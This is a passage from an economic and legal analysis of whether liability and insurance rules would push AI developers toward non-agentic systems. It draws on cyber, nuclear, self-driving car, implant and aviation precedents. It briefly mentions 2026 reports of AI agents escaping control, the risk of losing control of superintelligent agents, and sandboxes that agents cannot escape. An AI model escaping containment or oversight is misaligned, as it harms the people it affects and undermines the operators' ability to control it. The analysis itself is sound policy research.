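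Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to provide the $2 billion, Trout proposes that the leading developers form a mutual, an insurer owned by its customers. A mutual could borrow engineers from its members and share safety research among them. If the developers didn't form one, the government could make insurers pool their money to offer the cover, which would probably cost developers more.

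At a 10 percent rate, $2 billion of cover would cost $200 million a year, or 0.4 percent of revenue for a developer that earns $50 billion. The developer could afford that, but the price could still influence design. In the earlier comparison of three designs, the guarded agent earned $30 million a year more than the non-agentic system when the developer didn't have to pay for harm. On $2 billion of cover, a rate 1.5 percentage points higher for the agent would cancel out that difference in earnings. On the software firm's $10 million policy, the same rate increase would add only $150,000 a year.

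The proposal does not guarantee such a difference. Like the Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm, the mandate would apply to the most advanced developers, whatever kind of system they build. Scientist AI would cost less to insure only if the insurer believed it made a catastrophe less likely. If the insurer were a mutual, its owners would be the companies that sell agents. They would gain from making one another's agents safer, but would have little reason to set a price that pushed their main product off the market.

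An insurer's incentives also depend on the liability rule. Under negligence, courts often compare a company's precautions with those of the rest of its industry. A single insurer covering the whole industry would want every developer to meet that standard, but might not want the standard to rise, because a higher standard would lead to more successful claims. Under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault, the insurer would pay for the harm whatever the standard, so it would gain from any precaution that prevented enough harm. This is one reason Trout favors strict liability.

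Trout works for AIUC, which could benefit if lawmakers came to rely on insurers. Trout discloses this and says the research was finished before the job began and had no AIUC funding. The proposal also doesn't obviously promote AIUC, because it would have a mutual insure the largest risks, and Trout sees little need to require the everyday cover that AIUC sells.

### The warning from cyber insurance

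Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, doubt that insurers can make AI companies much safer. Their main evidence is cyber insurance, where insurers have had more than two decades to try to make their customers safer.

Cyber insurers had too little data, because companies didn't have to report most attacks and preferred to keep them quiet. Their data also went out of date as attackers changed their methods. Ransomware claims rose so sharply in 2019 and 2020 that insurers doubled or tripled many customers' premiums. Insurers also couldn't tell which customers were well protected. They relied on long questionnaires that missed important technical details, and more thorough inspections might have driven customers to a competitor. Most ended up basing premiums on a company's revenue or industry, so a company that spent more on security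 often saved nothing on insurance.

Even insurers that wanted to require better security had trouble knowing what to require, partly because the lawyers they provided after an attack sometimes discouraged investigators from recording which safeguards had failed. Such a record could help someone sue, so leaving it out reduced the customer's liability, but it did not make another attack less likely.

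Schwarcz and Wolff expect most of these problems to be at least as bad with AI agents. An agent's mistakes are often invisible to outsiders, experts don't agree on the best safeguards, and many companies rely on the same few models. They make an exception for self-driving cars, because crashes are public and frequent enough for insurers to study. This suggests that autonomy isn't the main obstacle to pricing, since insurers may find a self-driving car easier to price than a chatbot that gives bad advice in private.

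Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously instead of relying on yearly questionnaires, and they have agreed to require certain protections, such as a second proof of identity at login. Cyber insurance is also profitable overall. Trout reports that American cyber insurers paid out only about 32 percent of their premiums in claims in 2017, the year of the costly WannaCry and NotPetya attacks. But this low figure partly reflects how much they excluded, and it shows that they charged enough across all customers, not that they charged each one the right amount.

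The protections that cyber insurers agreed on are also cheap. Asking staff to enter a code when they log in costs far less than having someone approve every action an agent takes. If AI insurers follow the same pattern, they will probably agree on logs, spending limits and tests before they agree on human approval.

Trout's best reply is that crude prices can still be useful. If premiums depend only on a company's size, industry and how widely it deploys AI, they don't reward care, but they do make it more expensive to deploy more AI. In Shavell's terms, they affect the activity level, so they would add an incentive that negligence law hardly provides.

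It wouldn't necessarily favor non-agentic systems, however. Suppose an insurer charges a tenth of a product's profit. The guarded agent's profit falls from $90 million to $81 million and the non-agentic system's from $60 million to $54 million, so the developer still sells the agent, as it would at any percentage below 100. To change the choice of design, the insurer would have to charge for something that agents do and other systems don't, such as each action taken without approval. Cyber insurers based premiums on revenue because it was easy to check. The number of unapproved actions is much harder to check unless the insurer monitors the agent, as Harbor plans to do.

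Despite their disagreement, both sides want disclosure laws. Schwarcz and Wolff want to require companies to report AI incidents, partly because insurers could then price the risk better. Trout thinks insurers won't regulate AI companies well without the government's help.

### The precedent from nuclear power

The best precedent for Trout's proposal is American nuclear power. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, only the operator of a nuclear plant is liable for an accident, up to a cap, and the operator has to carry insurance. Trout's proposed liability rule for AI copies this regime. Insurers formed a pool, now called American Nuclear Insurers, which employs nuclear engineers, inspects the plants and adds a surcharge for those with worse safety ratings. Its ratings match the government regulator's reports fairly well.

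Nuclear insurers also estimated risk well, although they had almost no accidents to learn from. If an insurer charges $250,000 a year for $100 million of cover, with no allowance for expenses or profit, it is assuming a full loss about once in 400 years. A 1981 study applied similar reasoning to real premiums and found that insurers were assuming one serious accident for every 400 years of reactor operation. A 1975 government report had estimated one for every 20,000 years of operation. According to Trout, a later review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

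Nuclear plant operators also have a mutual that covers some of their other risks, and its members must join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that inspects plants and shares advice. The institute has more power than any AI insurer has today. Trout describes how, after a utility's managers ignored its warnings, it took them to the utility's board and the government regulator, which led to the firing of two top executives.

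Insurers have done much worse with disasters they never considered. Before 11 September 2001, most American business policies covered terrorism at no extra charge. The attacks cost insurers $32.5 billion, and many then excluded terrorism or raised prices enormously. Trout concludes that insurers can price a danger reasonably well once they know it exists. The escapes that AI companies reported in 2026 should help, because insurers now have real examples of agents getting out of control.

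The nuclear precedent is less encouraging for AI because the two industries differ. A nuclear plant stays in one place and changes slowly, so an inspection remains useful for some time. An AI developer can replace a model within months, and thousands of customers can give it different tools and permissions. Nuclear plants also need a government license, so their insurers add to the oversight of a strong public regulator. American AI developers don't need a comparable license, so insurers would have to do much more of the oversight.

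Nuclear insurers also cover only part of the risk. Adjusted for inflation, the most that American Nuclear Insurers will pay for an accident has hardly increased since 1957, and the law limits what operators owe beyond that. The insurers' accurate prices therefore don't show that anyone could price an unlimited AI catastrophe.

The nuclear precedent is also about making one technology safer rather than choosing a different one. Serious safety incidents at American nuclear plants have fallen by more than 90 percent, and Trout gives insurers part of the credit. But before 1957, utilities largely refused to build nuclear plants because they couldn't get affordable insurance. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act partly to remove that obstacle, and the insurance it required helped utilities start building.

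## How much of the cost can developers shift or escape?

AI developers may pay for much less than the harm their agents do. They have no legal cap on what they owe, unlike operators of American nuclear plants, who pay for only part of a very large accident because Congress capped their liability. But some developers couldn't afford the damages, and a lot of harm never leads to a successful claim. Developers can also use contracts, or a person who approves the agent's actions, to shift the cost to somebody else. Each of these lowers the share of harm that a developer pays for (q in the earlier formula), so an agent has to do more harm before a non-agentic system becomes the more profitable product.

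### Companies that can't pay

Lawyers call a company judgment-proof if it has too few assets to pay the damages it may owe. Suppose an agent has a 1 percent chance each year of causing a $100 billion loss. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but a developer with $20 billion in assets faces an expected cost of only $200 million a year. A safeguard that removed the risk for $300 million a year would prevent more harm than it cost, but the developer would save money by not buying it.

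Using figures from mid-2025, Trout asked which developers could pay $20 billion in damages, about the most that insurers could cover for one company. The largest single policies, for airlines and nuclear operators, are in the low billions, and a few companies combine several of them.

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft could each have paid the victims of a disaster, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller startups such as Mistral and Cohere would probably have gone bankrupt. Their main assets were software and skilled staff, which are hard to turn into money for victims. California doesn't enforce agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so many of the staff could have left. OpenAI and Anthropic were in between, and both would probably have needed investors to put in more money just after the disaster.

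The finances of these companies have changed so much that the test needs rerunning.

| Developer | Mid-2025 | Could it pay $20 billion then? | Late 2026 | Could it pay now? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Valued at about $60 billion, revenue of about $2 billion a year | Only with new investment | Valued at about $1.4 trillion, revenue of $17 billion in one quarter | Yes |
| OpenAI | Valued at $300 billion, revenue of $3.7 billion in 2024 | Only with new investment | Seeking a valuation of $1.25 trillion, revenue of $10 billion in one quarter | Probably |
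| xAI | Valued at $80 billion, revenue of about $100 million a year | Probably, with Elon Musk's backing | Part of SpaceX | Probably, if victims can reach SpaceX's assets |

Anthropic could now pay a $20 billion judgment with roughly a tenth of the money it has. *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company had $146.6 billion in liquidity on 30 September, according to its November 2026 securities filing. That figure includes a credit line, which lenders might not leave open after a catastrophe, but most of the money was the company's own. Among companies that aren't banks, only Google and Berkshire Hathaway held more cash at the end of June, according to *Anthropic’s financials are surprisingly strong* (Williams, 2026). Anthropic then sold shares to the public in November. CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after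 record IPO* puts the proceeds at $81.3 billion, and other reports put them above $100 billion.

OpenAI is harder to judge. It raised $122 billion in March and another $11 billion in November, according to *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026). It expects to burn $45 billion in cash this year and $40 billion next year, according to *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026). If investors have paid in full, this year's fundraising exceeds this year's expected cash burn by $88 billion, which would be plenty.

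In 2025, Trout hoped that OpenAI could raise more money if it had to, but that now looks less certain. The company has spent the fall trying to close a $20 billion funding round, the same amount as in the test, even though no disaster has frightened investors. Dina adds that OpenAI has no credit rating from the major agencies, so borrowing is expensive.

A parent company generally isn't liable for what its subsidiary owes. SpaceX now owns xAI, as Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic files for IPO* notes, and raised $75 billion when it went public in June, but a victim of an xAI agent might not be able to collect from SpaceX. A rich company can therefore keep a risky business in a subsidiary with few assets of its own. Courts make exceptions, but mostly when the parent has abused the arrangement.

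Large cash reserves can also be misleading, because developers have promised much of the money to suppliers. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895 billion, nearly all of it on computing. About $70 billion of that falls due by September 2027, according to *Anthropic更新招股书*, a Chinese business report by 吕 (2026). A $20 billion judgment therefore wouldn't stop Anthropic from paying its suppliers next year, but a much larger one might. Tully (2026) calculates in *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* that Anthropic can't cancel about 70 percent of its $630 billion in major computing contracts.

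In a bankruptcy, victims would usually share what was left with suppliers and other unsecured creditors. If a developer went bankrupt with $200 billion in assets, owing $100 billion to victims and $300 billion to suppliers, everyone would get half of what they were owed. Without the suppliers' claims, the victims would have been paid in full.

Trout concludes that judgment-proofness, or being unable to pay full damages, isn't the main reason frontier developers take too little care. Trout's earlier work, like Weil's, had treated it as the main problem. The standard theory assumes that a company cares only about the money it has now, and leaves out future profits and everything else its owners would lose in a bankruptcy. Trout guesses that neither Sam Altman nor Elon Musk would act very differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident.

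The late-2026 figures mostly strengthen this conclusion, since a developer worth $1.4 trillion has far more to lose than its cash. However, Trout picked $20 billion because insurers could cover it, and an AI disaster could cause more damage than that. Companies that could pay $20 billion would be unable to pay $5 trillion.

### Harm too large for any court or insurer

American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus of about $1.1 trillion, according to Trout, so a single $1 trillion disaster would use up nearly all of it. If several developers were jointly liable, as Aguirre proposes, five companies with $200 billion each could pay $1 trillion between them, but an engineered pandemic could cost many times that. To address this, Weil proposes making developers pay punitive damages for smaller accidents before anything so large happens.

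Developers may also expect the government to rescue them and take less care as a result, a tendency economists call "charity hazard." If the government paid the victims of an AI disaster to keep an important developer in business, the developer would escape the cost.

In the worst case, nobody would be left to sue or to hear the case, so a developer that thinks only about damages would give that risk no weight. This is a serious problem for the idea that liability could lead companies to build non-agentic AI, because Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI largely to prevent people from losing control of superintelligent agents, and liability is weakest against that danger.

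Liability for smaller disasters might still help indirectly. Trout expects that precautions against catastrophes that insurers can cover would also reduce the risk of larger ones, to the extent that they share causes. A test environment that an agent can't escape is useful whether the agent would have done $1 billion of damage or $1 trillion. But if the largest risks come from much more capable systems, precautions that work on today's agents may fail on those systems.

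### Harm that victims can't prove or don't sue over

A developer that can afford to pay damages can still avoid them if no victim can prove where the harm came from. Suppose criminals break into 100 small businesses a year, and one developer's agents start causing another 60 break-ins a year that look the same. The chance that an agent caused any particular break-in is 60 in 160, or about 38 percent. Courts require more than 50 percent, so all the victims lose and the developer pays nothing for the 60 break-ins its agents caused.

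If the agents had caused 120 break-ins and other people or programs had caused 100, the chance that the agents were behind any given break-in would have been 55 percent. If courts accepted such statistics as proof, the developer would then have to pay for all 220. The more-likely-than-not rule gives a developer a strong reason to keep its agents' share of the break-ins below half, but much less reason to reduce their number from 60 to zero.

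A victim might be able to use an agent's log to prove exactly which break-ins it carried out, but must first find out whose agent it was, and the developer or deployer usually has the log. Even with the log, nobody may be able to explain why the model acted as it did. In *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence*, the lawyer Htin proposes that courts presume negligence when an AI system causes harm that nobody can explain. The developer could rebut the presumption by showing that it had followed a recognized standard, such as the risk management framework of the US standards agency NIST. Texas already offers some protection to developers who follow that framework.

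More victims would be compensated under Htin's rule, but a developer that followed the standard could avoid paying without making its agent any less autonomous. Developers would probably produce a lot of careful documentation under the rule, and some of it would be useful.

Other harm is easy to prove but too small to sue over, such as the $31.43 that OpenAI's Operator spent on eggs. If an agent made that mistake with a million customers, they would lose $31 million in total, but hardly any would hire a lawyer. Trout mentions a less visible case, in which developers' collection of personal data might do long-term harm to many users who don't know about it.

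Class actions, which combine many people's similar claims into one lawsuit, exist for this situation, but companies can ask customers to give up the right to join them. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms barred class actions and sent most disputes with American customers to individual arbitration, a private procedure that replaces a court case. Such terms don't bind state officials, which is one reason suits like California's matter.

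### Agents with nobody behind them who can pay

Some developers publish their models for anyone to download. The user in the gym booking case could have paired OpenClaw with one of these models instead of Claude. Suppose a student with $3,000 in savings does this, removes the model's safeguards, and leaves the agent running over a weekend. If the agent does $200,000 of damage to a stranger's servers, the student is liable but can't pay.

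The stranger could sue whoever published the model. The publisher would reply that the student had changed the model and that it couldn't monitor what he did with it. The publisher might also be in another country or a volunteer project with no money. In Europe, the new Product Liability Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity.

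Htin warns that holding publishers strictly liable for all later misuse could stifle open-source development, and gives this as one reason to prefer negligence. Strict liability might also hinder work on Scientist AI, because the nonprofits and universities that could help develop it would have trouble paying for harm caused by other people's misuse.

Open models also limit how much pressure the law can put on commercial developers. If liability makes a commercial agent 20 percent more expensive, some customers will download a free model and build an agent themselves. The commercial developer then sells fewer agents, but the total number in use may hardly change, and the ones customers build have no solvent company that can pay damages or switch them off.

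### What customers sign away

Developers use contracts to limit what they owe their customers. In 2025, OpenAI's consumer terms capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the customer had paid for the service in the previous 12 months. Anthropic's used the same $100 but counted only six months of payments. Both companies also offered their services "as is", meaning they didn't promise accurate or reliable results. OpenAI's terms required business customers to indemnify it, or cover its costs, if other people brought claims over the customers' use of the service. Companies revise these terms often, and large customers can negotiate better ones.

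Suppose the online shop pays $20,000 a year for its agent under a contract that includes an indemnity and caps the developer's liability at 12 months of fees. If the agent deletes orders worth $500,000, the shop can recover at most $20,000, or 4 percent of its loss, even if the developer was careless.

If the agent instead does $500,000 of damage to another company's servers, the cap doesn't apply, because that company never agreed to it. That company can sue the developer for the full amount. The developer can then demand the $500,000 from the shop under the indemnity, so the shop may end up paying.

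The law restricts some of these clauses. Under the EU directive, a manufacturer can't use a contract to limit what it owes an injured person. American courts often refuse to enforce limits on liability for gross negligence, or for physical injuries from defective products. Neither rule helps the shop much, because it is a business that lost data through ordinary carelessness.

Shifting the cost to the shop doesn't necessarily make agents less safe. The shop decides what its agent may do, so if it bears the loss, it has a reason to restrict the agent's permissions or ask for a system that only explains the flaw. But the owner will see that reason only if they have read the indemnity and believe the agent might do something terrible. A shop that couldn't pay $500,000 would have less reason to worry about owing it, and the developer would be left with most of the bill.

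### Human approval that moves the blame

A company can have a person approve an agent's actions. Approval prevents harm if that person can recognize a bad action and stop it, but otherwise it may do little except provide somebody to blame. Htin uses the term "liability sponge" for an operator who bears the consequences of a failure in the system's design.

People are bad at checking machines that usually work. Htin describes a 2016 experiment in which a robot guided people out of a building during a simulated fire. The robot had malfunctioned earlier, but every participant followed it toward a blocked exit instead of using a clearly marked safe one. This is automation bias, the tendency to trust an automated decision despite evidence against it.

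Attention also fades when there is nothing to do. Before Sriwijaya Air Flight 182 crashed in 2021, the automatic throttle malfunctioned, and the pilots didn't check their engine instruments for several minutes. By the time the autopilot disconnected, they couldn't recover. Sometimes even an attentive person can't check the system's work. If a hospital buys an AI system because it detects tumors that doctors can't see, a doctor can't confirm its findings by looking at the same scan.

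Htin's main example of a liability sponge is the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car's software had failed to classify the pedestrian correctly, and the driver had been streaming a television show. Prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide. Although the driver took most of the blame, Uber still paid a settlement to the victim's family. The case is better evidence that human approval can protect a company from criminal charges and bad publicity than that it saves the company money.

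Whether human approval shifts the cost of harm depends on who employs the approver. If an engineer at the online shop approves a harmful change, the shop is liable for the engineer's carelessness, so it gains nothing by blaming the engineer. The agent's developer may gain a lot, because it can argue that the shop's own engineer reviewed and accepted the change. Requiring customers to press an approval button may therefore be a developer's cheapest safeguard against liability.

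Suppose an agent proposes 400 changes a day, and one of them is harmful. An engineer who reviews them all in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each and will probably approve nearly everything. If the agent asks for approval only for the 12 riskiest changes, the engineer has 40 minutes for each. Reviewing only those 12 is much more likely to prevent harm, provided that the harmful change is among them.

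Htin suggests several ways to make human approval more effective. The system can show how uncertain it is, and the company can train approvers to recognize failures. The company can also make approvers think before they see the machine's answer. In Htin's example, a judge writes down the reasons for a sentence before seeing a computer's risk score, and must reconcile the two if they differ. The shop's engineer could list which files a repair ought to touch before opening the agent's plan.

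The shop could also slip known bad changes into the queue and count how many the engineer catches. Approval is reducing harm if the engineer stops nine out of ten, but mostly shifting liability if the engineer stops only one. Courts could ask for this kind of evidence. Htin would treat a company as negligent if it put a person in the loop without designing the work so that the person could do it.

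Human review can be just as weak with non-agentic systems. An engineer who copies 400 patches a day from a chatbot into the live site checks them no better than one who presses "approve" 400 times for an agent. The developer of the chatbot might pay less because a person made each change, even though customers lose just as many orders. Some of the legal advantage of a non-agentic design is therefore real only if its users have time to think about its advice.

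### What a developer would lose by giving up agents

Even a developer that expected to pay for all the harm its agents caused would have to compare that cost with the business it would lose by giving them up. Agents are a large part of developers' business. Landymore's *OpenAI Is Hitting Serious Financial Trouble* (2026) attributes Anthropic's lead among business customers to its agents and coding tools. Deutscher reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, partly credited coding tools for faster growth in the second half of 2026.

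Suppose half of Anthropic's revenue depends on agents. At the third-quarter rate, that is $34 billion a year. If customers spent half as much on a non-agentic replacement, Anthropic would still lose $17 billion a year, and it couldn't save much on computing because it has already committed to so much of it. Liability for agents would match that loss only if the company had to pay nearly one $20 billion judgment every year. So far, the known damages for harm by autonomous agents are far smaller.

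A developer that gave up agents would also lose value in the stock market. Scripps News' *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026) reports that the initial share price valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion. That is about 22 times its annualized third-quarter revenue. Investors pay that much only if they expect years of rapid growth, which would be hard to promise without agents.

Investors know about the legal risk. An analyst interviewed in Morningstar's *Anthropic’s IPO will be huge—and risky* expected operational risk to grow as agents get more autonomy, and named legal liability as one of the consequences. Yet less than a week after four nonprofits asked a court to freeze development at Anthropic and four of its competitors, Anthropic's shares sold for more than the $70 to $78 estimated in its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). Share prices depend on many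 things, but investors evidently didn't expect lawsuits to end the business.

Competition makes it harder for one developer to guard against rare catastrophes alone. As Trout argues, it rewards developers for preventing everyday mistakes but hardly at all for preventing catastrophes. A startup that is losing money is more immediately threatened by falling behind than by a lawsuit that may never come. Some of the damage from a catastrophe would also fall on the responsible developer's competitors, because customers would lose trust in the whole industry.

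Mowshowitz (2026) reads Anthropic's filing in a similar way in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. In his reading, the company won't slow down on its own, thinks the rest of the industry would have to join in, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails to speed up its own research with AI.

Liability applies to every developer in a market, and this changes its effect. Suppose a developer makes a profit of $15 when its agent does a $100 repair job, and could make $8 by selling the customer a non-agentic system instead. If the developer has to pay an average of $10 per job for accidents and its competitors don't, it can't raise its price without losing customers. Its profit on the agent falls to $5, so it would make more by switching to the non-agentic system.

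If all competitors face the same $10 accident cost per job, they can all raise their prices to about $110, so customers pay for the accidents and each developer still makes about $15 per job. Even if a tenth of customers decide the job isn't worth $110, a developer makes $1,350 from every hundred customers it had before, compared with $800 from the non-agentic system, so it keeps selling agents.

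The shared cost may still reduce total harm more. If only one developer pays, its customers can buy the same agent elsewhere and the accidents will happen there instead, whereas a cost on every developer eliminates a tenth of the jobs. Developers can also pay different amounts under a shared rule. One that cuts its accident costs from $10 to $4 per job can undercut its competitors or keep an extra $6, so it has a good reason to make its agent safer and very little reason to stop selling it.

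## Has liability changed the design of other products?

Under most of the invented figures so far, developers facing higher accident costs would probably make their agents safer and keep selling them. Real companies have sometimes reacted differently. Makers of cars, implant materials and small aircraft have all faced costly lawsuits, and researchers have measured some of the effects.

### Taxis without a driver

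*Insuring emerging risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 to Level 5. At Level 2, which includes Tesla's Autopilot, the car steers, brakes and accelerates, but a human driver must stay attentive. At Level 4, the car does all the driving within a limited area. Waymo runs Level 4 taxis with nobody at the wheel.

Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re compared these taxis with human drivers by counting liability claims, which people make when somebody else's car injures them or damages their property. Their larger study, from 2024, covered 25.3 million miles in San Francisco, Phoenix, Los Angeles and Austin. According to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), the taxis had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims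 than human drivers in general. They had 86 percent fewer property damage claims and 90 percent fewer injury claims than people driving the newest cars, which have modern safety aids.

Waymo helped write the claims study, and its injury result is based on two claims, compared with about 26 expected for human drivers. But a comparison of police reports over 7.1 million miles also favored the taxis, which had 80 percent fewer crashes with a reported injury. By December 2025 the taxis had driven 170.7 million miles, nearly seven times as far as in the claims study. There appears to be no newer public count of their claims.

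More autonomy can therefore lower liability costs if the machine does the job better than the person it replaces, and an insurer that charged extra for autonomy itself would overcharge Waymo. In an earlier example, a company's staff caused $20 million of harm a year but cost it only $8 million in damages. Strict liability discouraged the company from replacing them with an agent that caused $12 million of harm. If the agent reduced harm as much as Waymo's taxis reduced claims, it would cause only about $2 million, and the company would choose it even under strict liability.

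The taxis are a safer product, but it is hard to say how much of that is due to liability. Waymo would have needed a good safety record anyway. In 2023, California suspended the permits of Waymo's competitor Cruise after a crash that badly injured a pedestrian, and General Motors, which owned Cruise, later gave up on robotaxis.

Liability for Waymo's taxis does, however, fall on the company that can make them safer. Waymo develops the driving system and runs the taxis, so it can't blame a driver or a customer, and safety improvements save it money on claims. Developers of AI agents, by contrast, usually share control with the businesses that use them.

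### Did Tesla keep the driver to keep the driver responsible?

A Level 2 system requires the driver to supervise it, so the manufacturer can blame the driver for a crash. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S on Autopilot in Key Largo, Florida, when he dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles an hour and hit a parked Chevrolet, which struck a couple standing beside it. Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

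In August 2025, a federal jury found McGee 67 percent responsible and Tesla 33 percent. According to *Benavides v. Tesla*, Tesla has to pay $19.47 million to Benavides Leon's estate, $23.1 million to Angulo, and $200 million in punitive damages. The first two amounts are Tesla's 33 percent share of the victims' losses, so the losses came to $129 million.

Tesla owed about $86 million less in compensatory damages because the driver shared the blame. Punitive damages more than canceled that saving and left Tesla owing nearly twice the victims' total loss. That is still well below the threshold in the earlier comparison of three designs, where a developer had to expect damages of about 4.3 times the harm before it preferred the non-agentic system. Tesla's expected cost per crash was also much lower than this verdict suggests because, according to Fortune (2025), many similar cases had been dismissed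 or settled. The plaintiffs in this case had offered to settle for $60 million, and Tesla refused.

Autopilot couldn't drive safely on its own, which is probably why Tesla designed it to need a driver, although the verdict doesn't establish the reason. The driver also helped Tesla in court. Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) describes "blame the driver" as Tesla's litigation strategy and expresses doubt that juries will keep accepting it. An AI developer might benefit similarly from an approval button that customers press without looking.

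Tesla may still avoid paying much of the award, because its appeal is pending. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, and Insurance Journal quotes her finding that the evidence "more than supports" it. Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) argues that a company shouldn't face such a punishment when the jury mostly blamed the driver.

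The plaintiffs argued that Tesla should have stopped Autopilot from working on roads it wasn't built for. In a brief filed with other groups, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) also objects that this would give manufacturers a duty to add features that aren't standard in the industry. If the verdict survives that objection, plaintiffs suing over an AI agent could more easily argue that its developer should have restricted it in ways that competitors don't. Such a restriction would still be a guardrail, since the plaintiffs wanted Tesla to limit where Autopilot could drive and didn't ask it to remove the system.

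So far, the clearest change is in how Tesla handles lawsuits. It has settled several since the verdict, including one in September 2026 over a Model S that hit a parked fire truck, according to 凤凰网's *特斯拉就2023年Autopilot致死诉讼达成和解，避免陪审团审判* (2026). The judge in that case had let the plaintiffs argue that the name "Autopilot" misled buyers. Electrek puts the claims against Tesla at up to $14.5 billion. Lawmakers could also reduce the pressure from liability. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems died in committee in March 2026, but its sponsor can introduce it again.

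Volvo's chief executive promised in 2015 that the company would accept full liability for crashes while its cars were driving themselves, though it had no such car to sell. Mercedes-Benz later made a similar commitment for Drive Pilot, a Level 3 system that lets the driver look away from the road until the car asks for help. At its US launch, Drive Pilot worked only on certain highways in California and Nevada, at up to 40 miles an hour. Regulation and the technology partly explain those limits, but a company that agrees to pay for crashes also has a strong reason to restrict its system to easy roads. An AI developer that accepted liability for its agent might likewise let it work alone only on a short list of tasks.

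A company that can no longer blame the driver can make the car less autonomous, or it can try to remove the driver altogether. When the jury ruled, Tesla was planning to roll out driverless taxis around the country. Heavy liability for supervised AI agents could similarly lead some developers to drop the supervision, if they believe the agent is more reliable than the person checking it.

### The suppliers that left the implant market

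Liability drove some companies out of the market for implant materials. In the 1980s, Vitek was the leading American maker of jaw implants, and its implants contained a plastic from the chemical company DuPont. The implants began to break up inside patients, and Vitek went bankrupt in June 1990. Patients then sought compensation from DuPont, which could afford to pay them.

Galasso and Luo (2019) report in *When does product liability risk chill innovation?* that DuPont faced 651 lawsuits over implants containing its plastic. DuPont won every case that went to trial, but the litigation took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Each implant contained about five cents' worth of the plastic, so $40 million in sales would have required 800 million implants.

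DuPont stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Dow Chemical and Dow Corning did the same in 1992, after lawsuits over silicone breast implants. In an industry survey, about 60 percent of suppliers said they were unwilling to supply implant makers, mainly because they feared being sued.

Galasso and Luo explain the exit with a simple model. Suppose no implant maker would pay more than $1 for a unit of plastic, and demand rises steadily as the price falls. A supplier with no production costs earns the most by charging 50 cents, and half of the possible customers buy. If each unit also brings an expected legal cost of l dollars, the most profitable price becomes (1 + l)/2. With a legal cost of 40 cents, the supplier charges 70 cents and sells to 30 percent of possible customers. Once l reaches $1, no price is profitable, so the supplier stops selling to implant makers and keeps its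 other customers.

Galasso and Luo compared American patents for implants with those for other medical devices from 1985 to 1995. They left out jaw and breast implants, where the product failures themselves could have put inventors off. After 1990, implant patenting was 36 percent lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with other devices. Applications to the Food and Drug Administration to sell the highest-risk class of implants fell by about half on a similar comparison. Foreign companies, which could buy materials abroad more easily, cut their patenting less than American ones did. This suggests that the missing materials, and not only implant makers' own fear of lawsuits, were an important cause of the decline.

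Liability therefore reduced the number of new implants, but there is little sign that it led to safer materials. The suppliers' own patenting in the affected plastics didn't change significantly. Galasso and Luo estimate that the missing implants cost society at least $4.1 billion a year. This estimate doesn't subtract any benefit from fewer implant failures.

Earlier research on liability and innovation had found nearly the opposite. Galasso and Luo cite a study in which large American companies with higher liability insurance costs also spent more on research. In their own earlier work, medical device patenting fell in states that reduced doctors' liability for malpractice, perhaps because doctors then had less reason to want safer devices. The plastics suppliers, by contrast, knew little about how implants worked and earned almost nothing from them, so leaving the market was cheaper than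 making the implants safer.

Lawsuits against the device makers themselves seem to have had a narrower effect. In *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation*, Galasso and Luo (2026) find that leading medical device companies facing lawsuits introduced fewer new products, as did other companies selling the same kind of device. They find no such decline for other kinds of device, and no slowdown in the companies' patenting.

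Congress tried to bring the suppliers back with the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act of 1998. It lets a supplier get out of a lawsuit early if the supplier took no part in designing, testing or making the implant and the material wasn't defective. Within about five years, implant patenting had caught up with patenting for other devices. Galasso and Luo consider this only suggestive evidence that the act caused the recovery, because implant makers had also looked for new materials and offered suppliers better protection against lawsuits.

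They expect something similar could happen in AI, where a few large companies supply many small ones that might go bankrupt after a serious accident. When a startup builds an agent on an AI developer's model, the developer is in roughly DuPont's position. The Future of Life Institute's bill on catastrophic harm would likewise put liability on the developer rather than the startup.

But implant makers' purchases were worth only about 0.005 percent of what plastics suppliers earned from other industries. Agents are a large part of AI developers' business, so developers are unlikely to abandon them as easily. They could more plausibly refuse certain customers, such as a startup that wants to run hospital equipment. Developers also have more influence over safety than DuPont had, because a model's training affects how every agent built on it behaves.

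### Small aircraft before and after 1994

American companies shipped about 18,000 small aircraft in 1978 and 928 in 1994. Cessna stopped making piston-engine planes in the 1980s, and Piper went bankrupt. The industry blamed lawsuits, and most observers agreed, according to AIN (2024). In 1994, Congress passed the General Aviation Revitalization Act, which stops people from suing manufacturers over small planes or parts that are more than 18 years old.

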